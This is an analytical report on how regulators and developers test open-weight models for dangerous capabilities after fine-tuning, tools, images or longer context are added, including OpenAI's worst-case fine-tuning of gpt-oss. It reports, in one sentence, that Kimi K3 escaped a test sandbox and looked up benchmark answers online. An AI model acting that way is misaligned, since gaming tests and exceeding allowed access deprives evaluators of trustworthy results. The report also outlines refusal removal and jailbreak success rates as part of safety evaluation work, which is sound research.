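The definition had little practical effect. The order required companies to report their safety test results to the government, but until officials set detailed criteria, this requirement applied to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

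The order had also asked the telecommunications agency NTIA to study open weights. NTIA's July 2024 report found that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting them, but it left open the possibility of future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew, and it did not require developers to test modified versions. Because open models lag behind closed ones, officials get some warning, but monitoring can't undo a release if an upgrade later proves dangerous.

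### Two drafts of NIST's guidance

The most detailed federal advice comes from two drafts of a voluntary guide, NIST AI 800-1, written by the AI Safety Institute at the standards agency NIST. Both drafts use the executive order's definition.

The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) came close to asking developers to test the upgrades others are likely to add. It said they should assess what a misuser could do with a model's weights and "the ability to integrate it with other tools", by testing systems that evaluators have reasonably optimised for the task. If a misuser could put in more effort than the evaluators, the developer should allow for the resulting uncertainty. For the model finished in March, this would have meant testing it with access to a terminal, much as it would under the EU's Code.

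The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out five days before the revocation and omits that sentence. It asks evaluators to get the best performance they can by adjusting prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning "or other means", and to test the model again once it is part of a downstream system. Naming fine-tuning is an improvement, but the main text now discusses direct access to the weights in its advice on attacking safeguards and no longer in its advice on measuring capabilities. A developer could follow the new wording closely without considering what upgrades other people would add.

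Several other passages changed between the drafts.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long results hold | State the period that red-team results should cover | Consider what may become public about defeating safeguards |
| Safety margin | Gap between estimated risk and the developer's tolerance | Gap between estimated risk and expected real-world risk |
| If the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the deployment | Modify or delay it |
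| People who adapt or deploy the model | Not the focus | A section on their role |

The change to the safety margin matters most for retrofits. If R is the estimated risk, m the margin and T the most risk the developer will tolerate, the first draft's advice amounts to

R + m ≤ T

so a developer that expected retrofits to add a lot would have to hold back a model with a lower measured risk. In the second draft the margin is an allowance for error, with no stated limit to compare it with, although developers should still record why they judged the risk to be within their tolerance. Both drafts give the same reason for a margin, which is that misusers may learn new ways to "misuse or augment" a model after release. Among the evidence NIST cited for this was a study that gave language models chemistry tools. Neither draft suggests a size for the margin beyond saying that it should be larger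 for risks that are more severe or less certain.

### Tools and images in the second draft

The second draft's new appendices are more specific than its main text. For biology and chemistry, NIST suggests testing models with the tools human experts use, such as literature search and bioinformatics software. It mentions pilot studies by the US and UK institutes in which models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks with Python and bioinformatics packages. It also notes that image analysis may help a model troubleshoot laboratory work. Because users may find better tools after release, developers may want to forecast how much performance will rise.

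For cyberattacks, NIST advises giving the model a debugger, a web browser and any other tools an expert would use, and checking records of earlier attempts for tools the model tried to call but didn't have. Evaluators can try scaffolds on a separate set of practice tasks and use the best one in the real test. They can then estimate how much capability outsiders will add later, and should allow for more if existing scaffolds suit the model badly. NIST concedes that no evaluator can reproduce in a limited time what a community will do with a released model, and that better methods for estimating the gap are needed.

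The guidance gives good advice on tool use but is thinner on the other two common upgrades, image input and longer context. Evaluators should include several modalities "where relevant", which doesn't clearly oblige the developer of a text-only model to attach an image encoder. Longer context isn't on the list of additions to consider. The biology appendix warns that someone who stole a model's weights could retrain it on data its developer had filtered out. That passage seems to have been written with closed models in mind, since no one needs to steal the weights of an open model.

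Both drafts let developers save effort by comparing a new model with a "proxy model", an existing model whose risks people understand better. In the first draft, NIST accepted the proxy's results if the two models performed similarly across a broad range of tests, and asked for separate tests if the comparison was inconclusive or worrying. The second draft uses proxies mainly to forecast a model's abilities before training. Its biology appendix adds a shortcut for developers with few resources. If model A has been through laboratory studies and model B scores well below it on written troubleshooting questions, the developer may conclude that B's risk is manageable. Neither draft addresses whether B would still be behind A once both had the same upgrades.

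### What critics asked for

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of NIST's guidelines. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists marginal risk, open models and the supply chain among the main topics NIST revised in response.

NIST's clearest concession was on marginal risk. TechFreedom had complained that the first draft neglected it, and the second draft applies only to the "additional or novel" risk that a model introduces. NIST also gave open developers guidance that varies with their size and resources. It suggests that they offer a model through a hosted service before publishing its weights, set up a way to hear about misuse, and work with hosting sites to deal with versions made for harmful purposes.

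The AI Alliance says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations, but NIST only partly addressed the group's objection to developers having to micromanage what others do with their models. The new section on the supply chain covers eight groups, from cloud companies to the public, and advises people who adapt a model to start from the original developer's information and manage the risks of their own use. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised this expansion. But the guidance is still mainly for the original developer, who is still supposed to allow for what others may add.

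The trade association SIIA said that the first draft treated all powerful models alike, and that NIST should label a practice "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. NIST added a note acknowledging that some objectives may not be achievable with current science, in which case the practices may only bring developers closer to them. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked NIST to address misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. The second draft discusses agents that automate attacks but has no section on networks of agents.

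### Still a draft

NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version of its guide on misuse risks. Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025. A March 2026 note at the top of *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guide as an active initiative as of August 2025 and mentions nothing later than the second draft. Since that draft, NIST has published another document in the same series, NIST AI 800-4, which it says brings together current practices and challenges in monitoring AI systems after deployment.

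The institute that issued the drafts has changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on its recent test reports, and it is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* on its NIST page. Its tasks now include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and comparing American and foreign systems. It also represents the US abroad in opposing regulation that it considers burdensome. The page has no advice on modified models, so the second draft, from January 2025, is still the closest thing to a federal recommendation on retrofits.

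The White House has a newer testing framework, but its contents are not public. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August 2026, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that the framework was voluntary and dealt with the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The White House didn't disclose the text, the measures or a start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The text was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). MacCarthy's account suggests that the government's voluntary review excludes open-weight models.

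### How CAISI tests open models

CAISI's own tests better show what the US government does in practice. The fullest recent example is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated three weeks after Z.ai released the model's weights. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, including context length.

The cyber tests involved tools. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets in exploiting each one. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and 39.3% on CTF-Archive, while the closed model GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and 70.5%. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity when it came out, and about level with a closed model released four months earlier.

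CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models so that refusals wouldn't hide their abilities, but it didn't test any model with its trained-in refusals removed. For that reason, it calls its safeguard results a lower bound. Omitting this test probably made little difference to the cyber results, since GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI checked it on ten exploit tasks. The gap is larger in biology because CAISI measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The assessment therefore provides little evidence of how dangerous the model would be without its refusals.

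The report also gives some evidence of how much the set-up affects scores. Scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI adds that its results on a standard software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because prompts, scaffolds and token budgets differ. Someone with a better scaffold might therefore get better performance from GLM-5.2 than CAISI did.

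A second evaluation came early enough, in principle, to inform a release decision. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. In one test, models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access, though the simulation had no active defenders.

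The hosting arrangements limited the evaluators to a few cyber tests, and four days would have left Moonshot little time to respond. A score just under a threshold is also weak evidence that a model is really below it, because scores can vary between evaluations. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this comparison and 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report, a difference well beyond that report's 0.9-point error.

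Neither assessment reports any fine-tuning, added image encoder or extended context. CAISI thus tests open models roughly as their developers publish them, with ordinary agent tools attached, which is less than its predecessor told developers to do in the second draft. This may be because much of this work is meant to compare countries. CAISI (2026), for instance, concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. A standard set-up is suitable for ranking models, but it can't show the most capability someone could get from one.

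### What state laws require

California and New York each considered a bill that would have made developers responsible for modified versions of their models, but both enacted milder laws.

| Law | Status | Must developers consider later modification? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not explicitly |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Passed in June 2025, then amended | Yes |
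| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Start date of 1 January 2027 | Not explicitly |

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Its duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software, such as a released model connected to a terminal. Before release, the developer would have needed a procedure for testing whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have had to describe how that procedure dealt with changes made after training.

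Under SB 1047, the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. LLaVA's method for adding image input used about 10²⁰ operations, or 300,000 times less. The EU's threshold is similar, at a third of the original training compute, but SB 1047 stated explicitly that the original developer was responsible for all fine-tuned copies below its threshold.

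Opponents objected that no developer can control what strangers do with an open model. This was a serious worry for anyone planning to publish weights, although the bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. Governor Newsom vetoed it mainly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. That criticism applies to the size threshold and does not weaken the case for testing derivatives.

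A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but doesn't require developers to test derivatives. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new model or substantially modified version of their own. Deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or combine with other software, so releasing weights counts as deployment. Harm from such a combination can also count as a catastrophic risk if the model materially contributed to it. A careful developer could read this as a reason to consider retrofits, but a developer whose framework never mentioned them would probably still comply.

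SB 53 gives legal force to what developers promise. If a company's framework commits it to testing fine-tuned or tool-using versions and it skips the tests, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company can therefore lower its risk of a penalty by promising less testing.

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, required large developers to describe tests of whether a model could be modified, run with more computing power or combined with other software in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. This wording covers added tools, image input and probably longer context. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, which has no such requirement.

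The compute threshold also limits the reach of either state's law. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with an estimated 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirteenth of SB 53's threshold, so the law's duties for frontier models wouldn't apply to it no matter how many upgrades others added.

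## What developers' frameworks and release reports cover

Since neither EU nor US law specifies which upgrades to test, developers largely decide for themselves. Some publish a safety framework, which sets out the tests they think a model needs and the results that should stop a release. Most publish a model card or report with each new model. The frameworks written for open weights concentrate on fine-tuning and cover added tools, images and longer context in much less depth. The release reports of 2026 have similar gaps, although some of the newest models leave fewer upgrades for others to add because they already come with image input and a long context.

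### What the frameworks ask for

Concordia AI and Z.AI argue in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced outsider could get from it through fine-tuning. They call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step" for an open release.

They also divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agent software around it. The best-resourced actors have data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

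These groups could help a developer choose which retrofits to test. For example, almost anyone can connect a model to a terminal, while building a good image encoder for a very large model probably takes a professional team. The framework doesn't suggest using the groups this way. Its recommendations are for developers in general and don't bind Z.AI. It cites the release of GLM-5.3 as an example, so Z.AI can't have been following the finished text when it tested that model.

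The framework supplements a more general one that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many of the measures in the general framework, such as checking users' identities, work only while the developer controls access to the model.

Thinking Machines, an American company, released its first open-weight models in July 2026. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes widening access in stages, only when the evidence supports it, starting with hosted access and possibly ending with open weights. The company's tests should establish what harmful tasks a model can complete and what happens if someone removes the safeguards. The post doesn't specify which upgrades to test. The company describes it as a high-level framework and plans to publish a fuller one covering evaluations and the conditions for stopping a release.

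OpenAI commits to testing specialised versions of its models, and Meta commits to considering highly skilled attackers. Neither commitment specifies whether a text-only model needs to be tested with an image encoder.

### Inkling without its refusals

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. The models have 975 billion and 276 billion weights, according to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Both accept text, images and audio and can handle up to a million tokens. Because the models shipped with image input, the company could test it without guessing what others would add.

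Neither model was the most capable available, so the company mainly asked whether releasing them would add risk beyond that of existing open models. It didn't treat a favourable comparison as enough, so it also considered whether the models' range of inputs, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

Some of Thinking Machines' internal tests measured what its models knew about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Others covered misuse more broadly, including how the models behaved as agents with tools. A separate set paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The company found that the results on all of these tests were in line with those of other open models.

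Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and the four weapons fields, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users. None found abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed.

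Finally, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and cyber tests. These versions gave no additional help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open models.

Thinking Machines reports more than many developers do, but its test is weaker evidence than a full worst-case test. It describes the test as a way to elicit worst-case capabilities, but it trained the models to comply and doesn't mention training them to be better at biology or hacking. The result therefore shows what the models could already do once they stopped refusing. An attacker with good training examples might get further.

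The company also doesn't report whether the helpful-only versions had tools. That could matter, because Inkling scored 29.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 46.0% with tools. A general-knowledge test can't show how much tools would help in a dangerous field, but the higher score is a reason to run the weapons and cyber tests with tools.

The company also didn't publish scores for its dangerous capability tests, so outsiders can't tell how far either model was from a threshold. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

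The general benchmarks support the claim that stronger open models already existed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a terminal, Inkling scored 63.8%, GLM-5.2 82.7% and Kimi K2.6 71.3%. Kimi K2.6 also beat Inkling on a test of image questions, 79.0% to 73.5%, so Inkling probably added little for anyone who wanted a model that could both read images and use tools. The comparison on audio is less clear, because the Inkling card gives no audio scores for other open models and the Inkling-Small card gives them for only one, MiMo V2.5, which both Inkling models beat. Audio probably matters less than images for laboratory work or cyberattacks, though the company was right to include it in its multimodal tests.

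How easily people can run a model deserves more attention than it gets in the published assessment. A compressed version of Inkling-Small can run on one high-end chip, while the equivalent version of Inkling needs at least four. Yet the smaller model scored slightly higher on several coding and agent tests. Thinking Machines concluded that neither model meaningfully broadened access to dangerous abilities, because people could already download models at least as strong in those fields. This reasoning is sufficient only if those other models are also about as easy to run.

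### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.AI decided to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company wanted to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then more people gained access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights last.

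eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the delay did give defenders some time. Z.AI also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when it announced the model.

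According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai added protections that include screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and it doesn't appear to be strong. In simulated tests reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models, so independent confirmation would be useful.

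If refusals are that easy to bypass, the released model may, like GLM-5.2, already be close to a helpful-only version. A separate test with the safeguards removed would then be less informative, but still worth running, because a model that has stopped refusing may still hold back on difficult tasks. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, doesn't report such a test. The partners may have run one during the two weeks, but the framework's account of the release doesn't describe their tests or findings.

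### Testing tools with the web switched off

The *GLM-5.3* card describes tools more fully. Z.AI ran its cyber tests in Anthropic's Claude Code, which shows that an open model can readily work with another company's harness. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit, while GLM-5.2 solved 29 and 39.

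Both versions use the same base model, so later training alone more than doubled the scores on these exploitation tests. Z.AI describes the cyber ability as emergent, meaning it developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up this training. Axios reports that the company also had the model practise finding vulnerabilities. Few outsiders could match Z.AI's resources, but a developer that tests only the effects of removing refusals won't learn how much capability a well-funded group could add through further training.

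To prevent cheating, Z.AI turned off web tools in these cyber tests and let the model reach only a few approved sites, such as those it needed for installing software. In August, for example, Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But real attackers have web access, so Z.AI's scores leave out one of the easiest tools to add.

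Developers can keep web access and still deal with cheating. On Terminal-Bench, Thinking Machines scored a run as zero if a web search had turned up the solution. A developer could do the same in a dangerous capability test, or give the model a saved collection of technical documents with the answers removed. The developer could then compare scores with and without the extra material.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

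That comparison would be particularly useful for a model whose developer has deliberately limited its knowledge, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model in October 2026 and published the weights in early November. The company had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with more training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training to avoid extending what freely available models could do, but kept general coding tasks.

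Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. Constantin gives the scores for four models. The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21 tasks, the smallest number that fits all four percentages.

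| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the before-and-after scores, which few developers do. The scores also suggest that removing the data had a limited effect. The released model still scored far above its predecessor, and if the test did have 21 tasks, the removal lowered its score by only two tasks. A difference that small could be due to chance. But a larger test could produce the same percentages, and would make the drop more convincing.

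The removal also lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. Moonshot could therefore argue that its release added little marginal risk on this test, but if the test had 21 tasks, that argument depends on the result of a single task.

Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Leaving data out of the later training can't erase what K3 had already learned. Someone with enough computing power could also train the released model on security tasks again. The 90.5% score is a rough estimate of what they might recover, although different training could do better.

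Adding documents could be an easier way to restore what the model lacks. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out this weakness in filtering training data. In describing Moonshot's test, Maier mentions no run with a search tool or extra security documents. If the released model scored 90% with them, the removal would offer little protection against anyone who could find the same documents. If it stayed near 81%, the missing ability would probably depend more on practice than on facts.

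The answer may differ between fields. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous knowledge in biology comes from particular documents, such as protocols and experimental results, rather than from general reasoning. If so, removing training data should work better in biology than in hacking, where a model can do a lot with ordinary programming skill. But a search tool might also undo more of the benefit in biology, because it could return the documents the developer had removed.

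### Fewer upgrades left to add

The table compares these releases with Meta's Code World Model. "Not reported" means the published accounts don't mention a test, though the developer may still have run one.

| Developer | Release | Tools tested | Safeguards removed | Added modality tested | Context extended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling and Inkling-Small, July 2026 | Yes, but not reported for helpful-only versions | Yes | Not reported; images and audio built in | Not reported; 1 million tokens built in |
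| Z.AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Yes, without web tools | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; some coding tests used 1 million tokens |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Yes, as an agent on exploit tasks | Not reported | Not reported; images built in | Not reported; 1 million tokens built in |
| Meta | Code World Model, 2025 | Yes, including a command line and Python | No, planned for later reports | No, image tasks left out | No, longer tasks left out |

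None of these developers reports adding a new kind of input or extending the context for a dangerous capability test. This gap is small for Inkling and Kimi K3.1 Pro, because both came with image input and a million tokens of context. But a developer still has to use those features in its dangerous capability tests, since a model that accepts photographs can still be tested only on written biology questions.

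Image input is a more open question for GLM-5.3, whose card lists no image tests. Z.AI has also released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as multimodal. Someone who needs a model to read images could use Flash instead. Z.AI could also test Flash on laboratory photographs to get some indication of what image input might add to the larger model.

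These reports most clearly lack tests of a helpful-only version with a full set of tools, including web access. OpenAI came closer with gpt-oss, which it fine-tuned with a web browser for its biology tests.

Published versions show only part of what others do with a model after release. Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3, which mainly make it easier to run, and three fine-tuned ones. The same page counts about 410,000 downloads in a month. Connecting GLM-5.3 to a terminal or search engine doesn't change the weights, so someone can do it without uploading a new version for Z.AI to find.

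## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss before release

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained private versions of it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and tested them with access to a web browser and a terminal. This is the most detailed public example of a developer testing more than the model it shipped. Open models have improved so much since then that the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still worth studying because developers have published less detail about such tests for later releases.

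In its model card, OpenAI argued that testing an open model should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which describes only the published version.

OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The team fine-tuned a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b but didn't fine-tune the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It also left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from that threshold and a little more training was unlikely to get it there.

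### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect data on dangerous subjects and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on a finished one.

A $1 million budget is generous. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, it buys 400,000 GPU-hours, more than 3,500 times what LLaVA's recipe for adding image input used. OpenAI also used its best internal training methods, which few attackers could match.

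Some actors could enhance the model more than the adversary OpenAI assumed. METR, which reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the weights for others to develop further. The start-up might intend no harm and still give an attacker a much better starting point. OpenAI didn't ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary.

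### How OpenAI trained the private versions

The team mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is trained to make rewarded attempts more likely. To remove refusals, the team rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on general science questions.

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned. The training material included public and private sets of biology questions, and laboratory protocols containing mistakes that OpenAI's closed model o3 had inserted for gpt-oss to find. In early experiments, the model had lagged furthest behind experts at finding such mistakes. A novice would not have had the expertise to assemble some of this material.

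For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 high-school, college and uncategorised capture-the-flag challenges, using a terminal with common security-testing programs installed. The team kept the professional challenges for the final test. The model could also browse the web, so to stop it from looking up answers, the team blocked websites that o3 listed as publishing solutions, along with most pages that named a challenge or contained its hidden string. The team saw no cheating.

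OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to use tools, so the study mostly measures how much a model improves when someone trains it to use them in a dangerous field.

### Biology: large gains from a low starting point

The biology version improved substantially on many tests. The table compares it with human experts and with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
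| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long written answers on biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | Below | 1 point above |
| Finding mistakes in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The first row is the best argument for testing more than the model being released. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts.

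Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains to removing refusals and to browsing. The specialised training contributed less, and the model still scored below the experts on ProtocolQA even after training on similar material. Their charts include a version trained only to stop refusing, which helps to separate the effect of removing refusals from the others.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To see whether the halving had weakened gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. An attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the halved datasets. The comparison doesn't show how much an attacker could gain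 by restoring the hazardous material, which OpenAI lists as one way to make the model more capable.

Asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer didn't help on the practical know-how test.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more written tests, covering dangerous pathogens, standard laboratory methods, troubleshooting in virology and rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 (then a leading open model) with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks, agent tasks and manual probing. OpenAI reports that on this wider set of work, the fine-tuned model generally did better than R1 but was less reliable and thorough than o3.

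Two open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out too late for SecureBio's comparison. OpenAI tested them itself and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so the model's lead over other open models had largely disappeared before release.

These comparisons are now well out of date. By April 2026 SecureBio was running several of the same tests on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. Two of the comparison models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of the tests, so refusals can still hide much of a model's knowledge.

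### Cybersecurity: almost no gain

Training on 264 challenges raised the score on professional capture-the-flag challenges slightly, by less than the margin of error. In the model card, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. On five emulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models had some success with hints, but OpenAI reports in the model card that none solved a scenario even with them. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the discrepancy.

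Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that had helped most in biology, made little difference on the cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. The fine-tuned model didn't try its browser 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Blocking websites may have contributed to that. The blocks were needed for a fair test, but an attacker facing a known flaw can often read a published explanation of it.

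Most failures came from the model's poor general skills as an agent. It wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes calling tools and gave up too early on approaches that were working. Neither imitating a stronger model's successful attempts nor choosing the best of several possible next steps ever added more than four points.

The team also estimated how far an attacker could get by simply trying again. It fitted the scores to the formula

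S(k) = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where S(k) is the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt and α reflects how much the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, each attempt is a fresh chance. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes and retrying helps less. For example, with p at 10%, ten attempts would solve 65% of challenges if α were 1 but only 28% if it were 0.5. For gpt-oss, the team estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine could afford that many, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

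These weak results don't show that a terminal adds little to a model, because every version of gpt-oss in the cyber tests had one, including the original. The study measured the effect of extra training, not the effect of the terminal. The results also come from a 2025 model, and a year later Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a simulated attack on a whole company network. A model that manages its time and tools better might also get much more out of a browser.

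### What the study left out

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their software was simple. It gave the model a browser or a terminal, but no scaffold that tracks progress and hands parts of a task to other agents. Earlier research had found that such scaffolds improve performance. Combining gpt-oss with other models might also have raised its scores. The training data was fairly small and had gaps. It covered cryptography challenges well, for instance, but included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

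The team didn't fine-tune the rival open models or give them all the same tools. It used o3 as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get by other means, and Perplexity Deep Research to estimate what browsing might add to DeepSeek R1. This unequal treatment mostly favoured gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstated how much its release would add to what other open models could already do. Overstating the difference is safer than understating it, but its true size remains unknown.

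The most important omission for the question of retrofits is a test of gpt-oss with an added image encoder, which neither the paper nor the model card reports. The model card cites the lack of image input as reassuring, because a text-only model is of limited use for laboratory work that depends on seeing things. But that limit could last only until someone added an encoder, which the adversary in the study had enough money to do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory added one to gpt-oss-20b later the same month.

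The virology test has 322 questions, many of them about laboratory images, and OpenAI used only the 101 that needed no image. This was reasonable for comparing text-only models, but it left out more than two-thirds of an available test that was well suited to a version of gpt-oss that could read images.

OpenAI could also have tried the cheaper check of giving the model an expert's written description of each image. Neither document reports this.

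Neither reports a context longer than the 131,072 tokens gpt-oss came with. This matters less, because that context was already long and the failures in the cyber tests seem to have come more from poor judgement than from running out of context.

### What the reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before release. It explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it asked for a review of its methods and results, rather than a repeat of the experiments, because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and skill to repeat them. This is plausible, but it means nobody independently checked before release how dangerous others could make the model.

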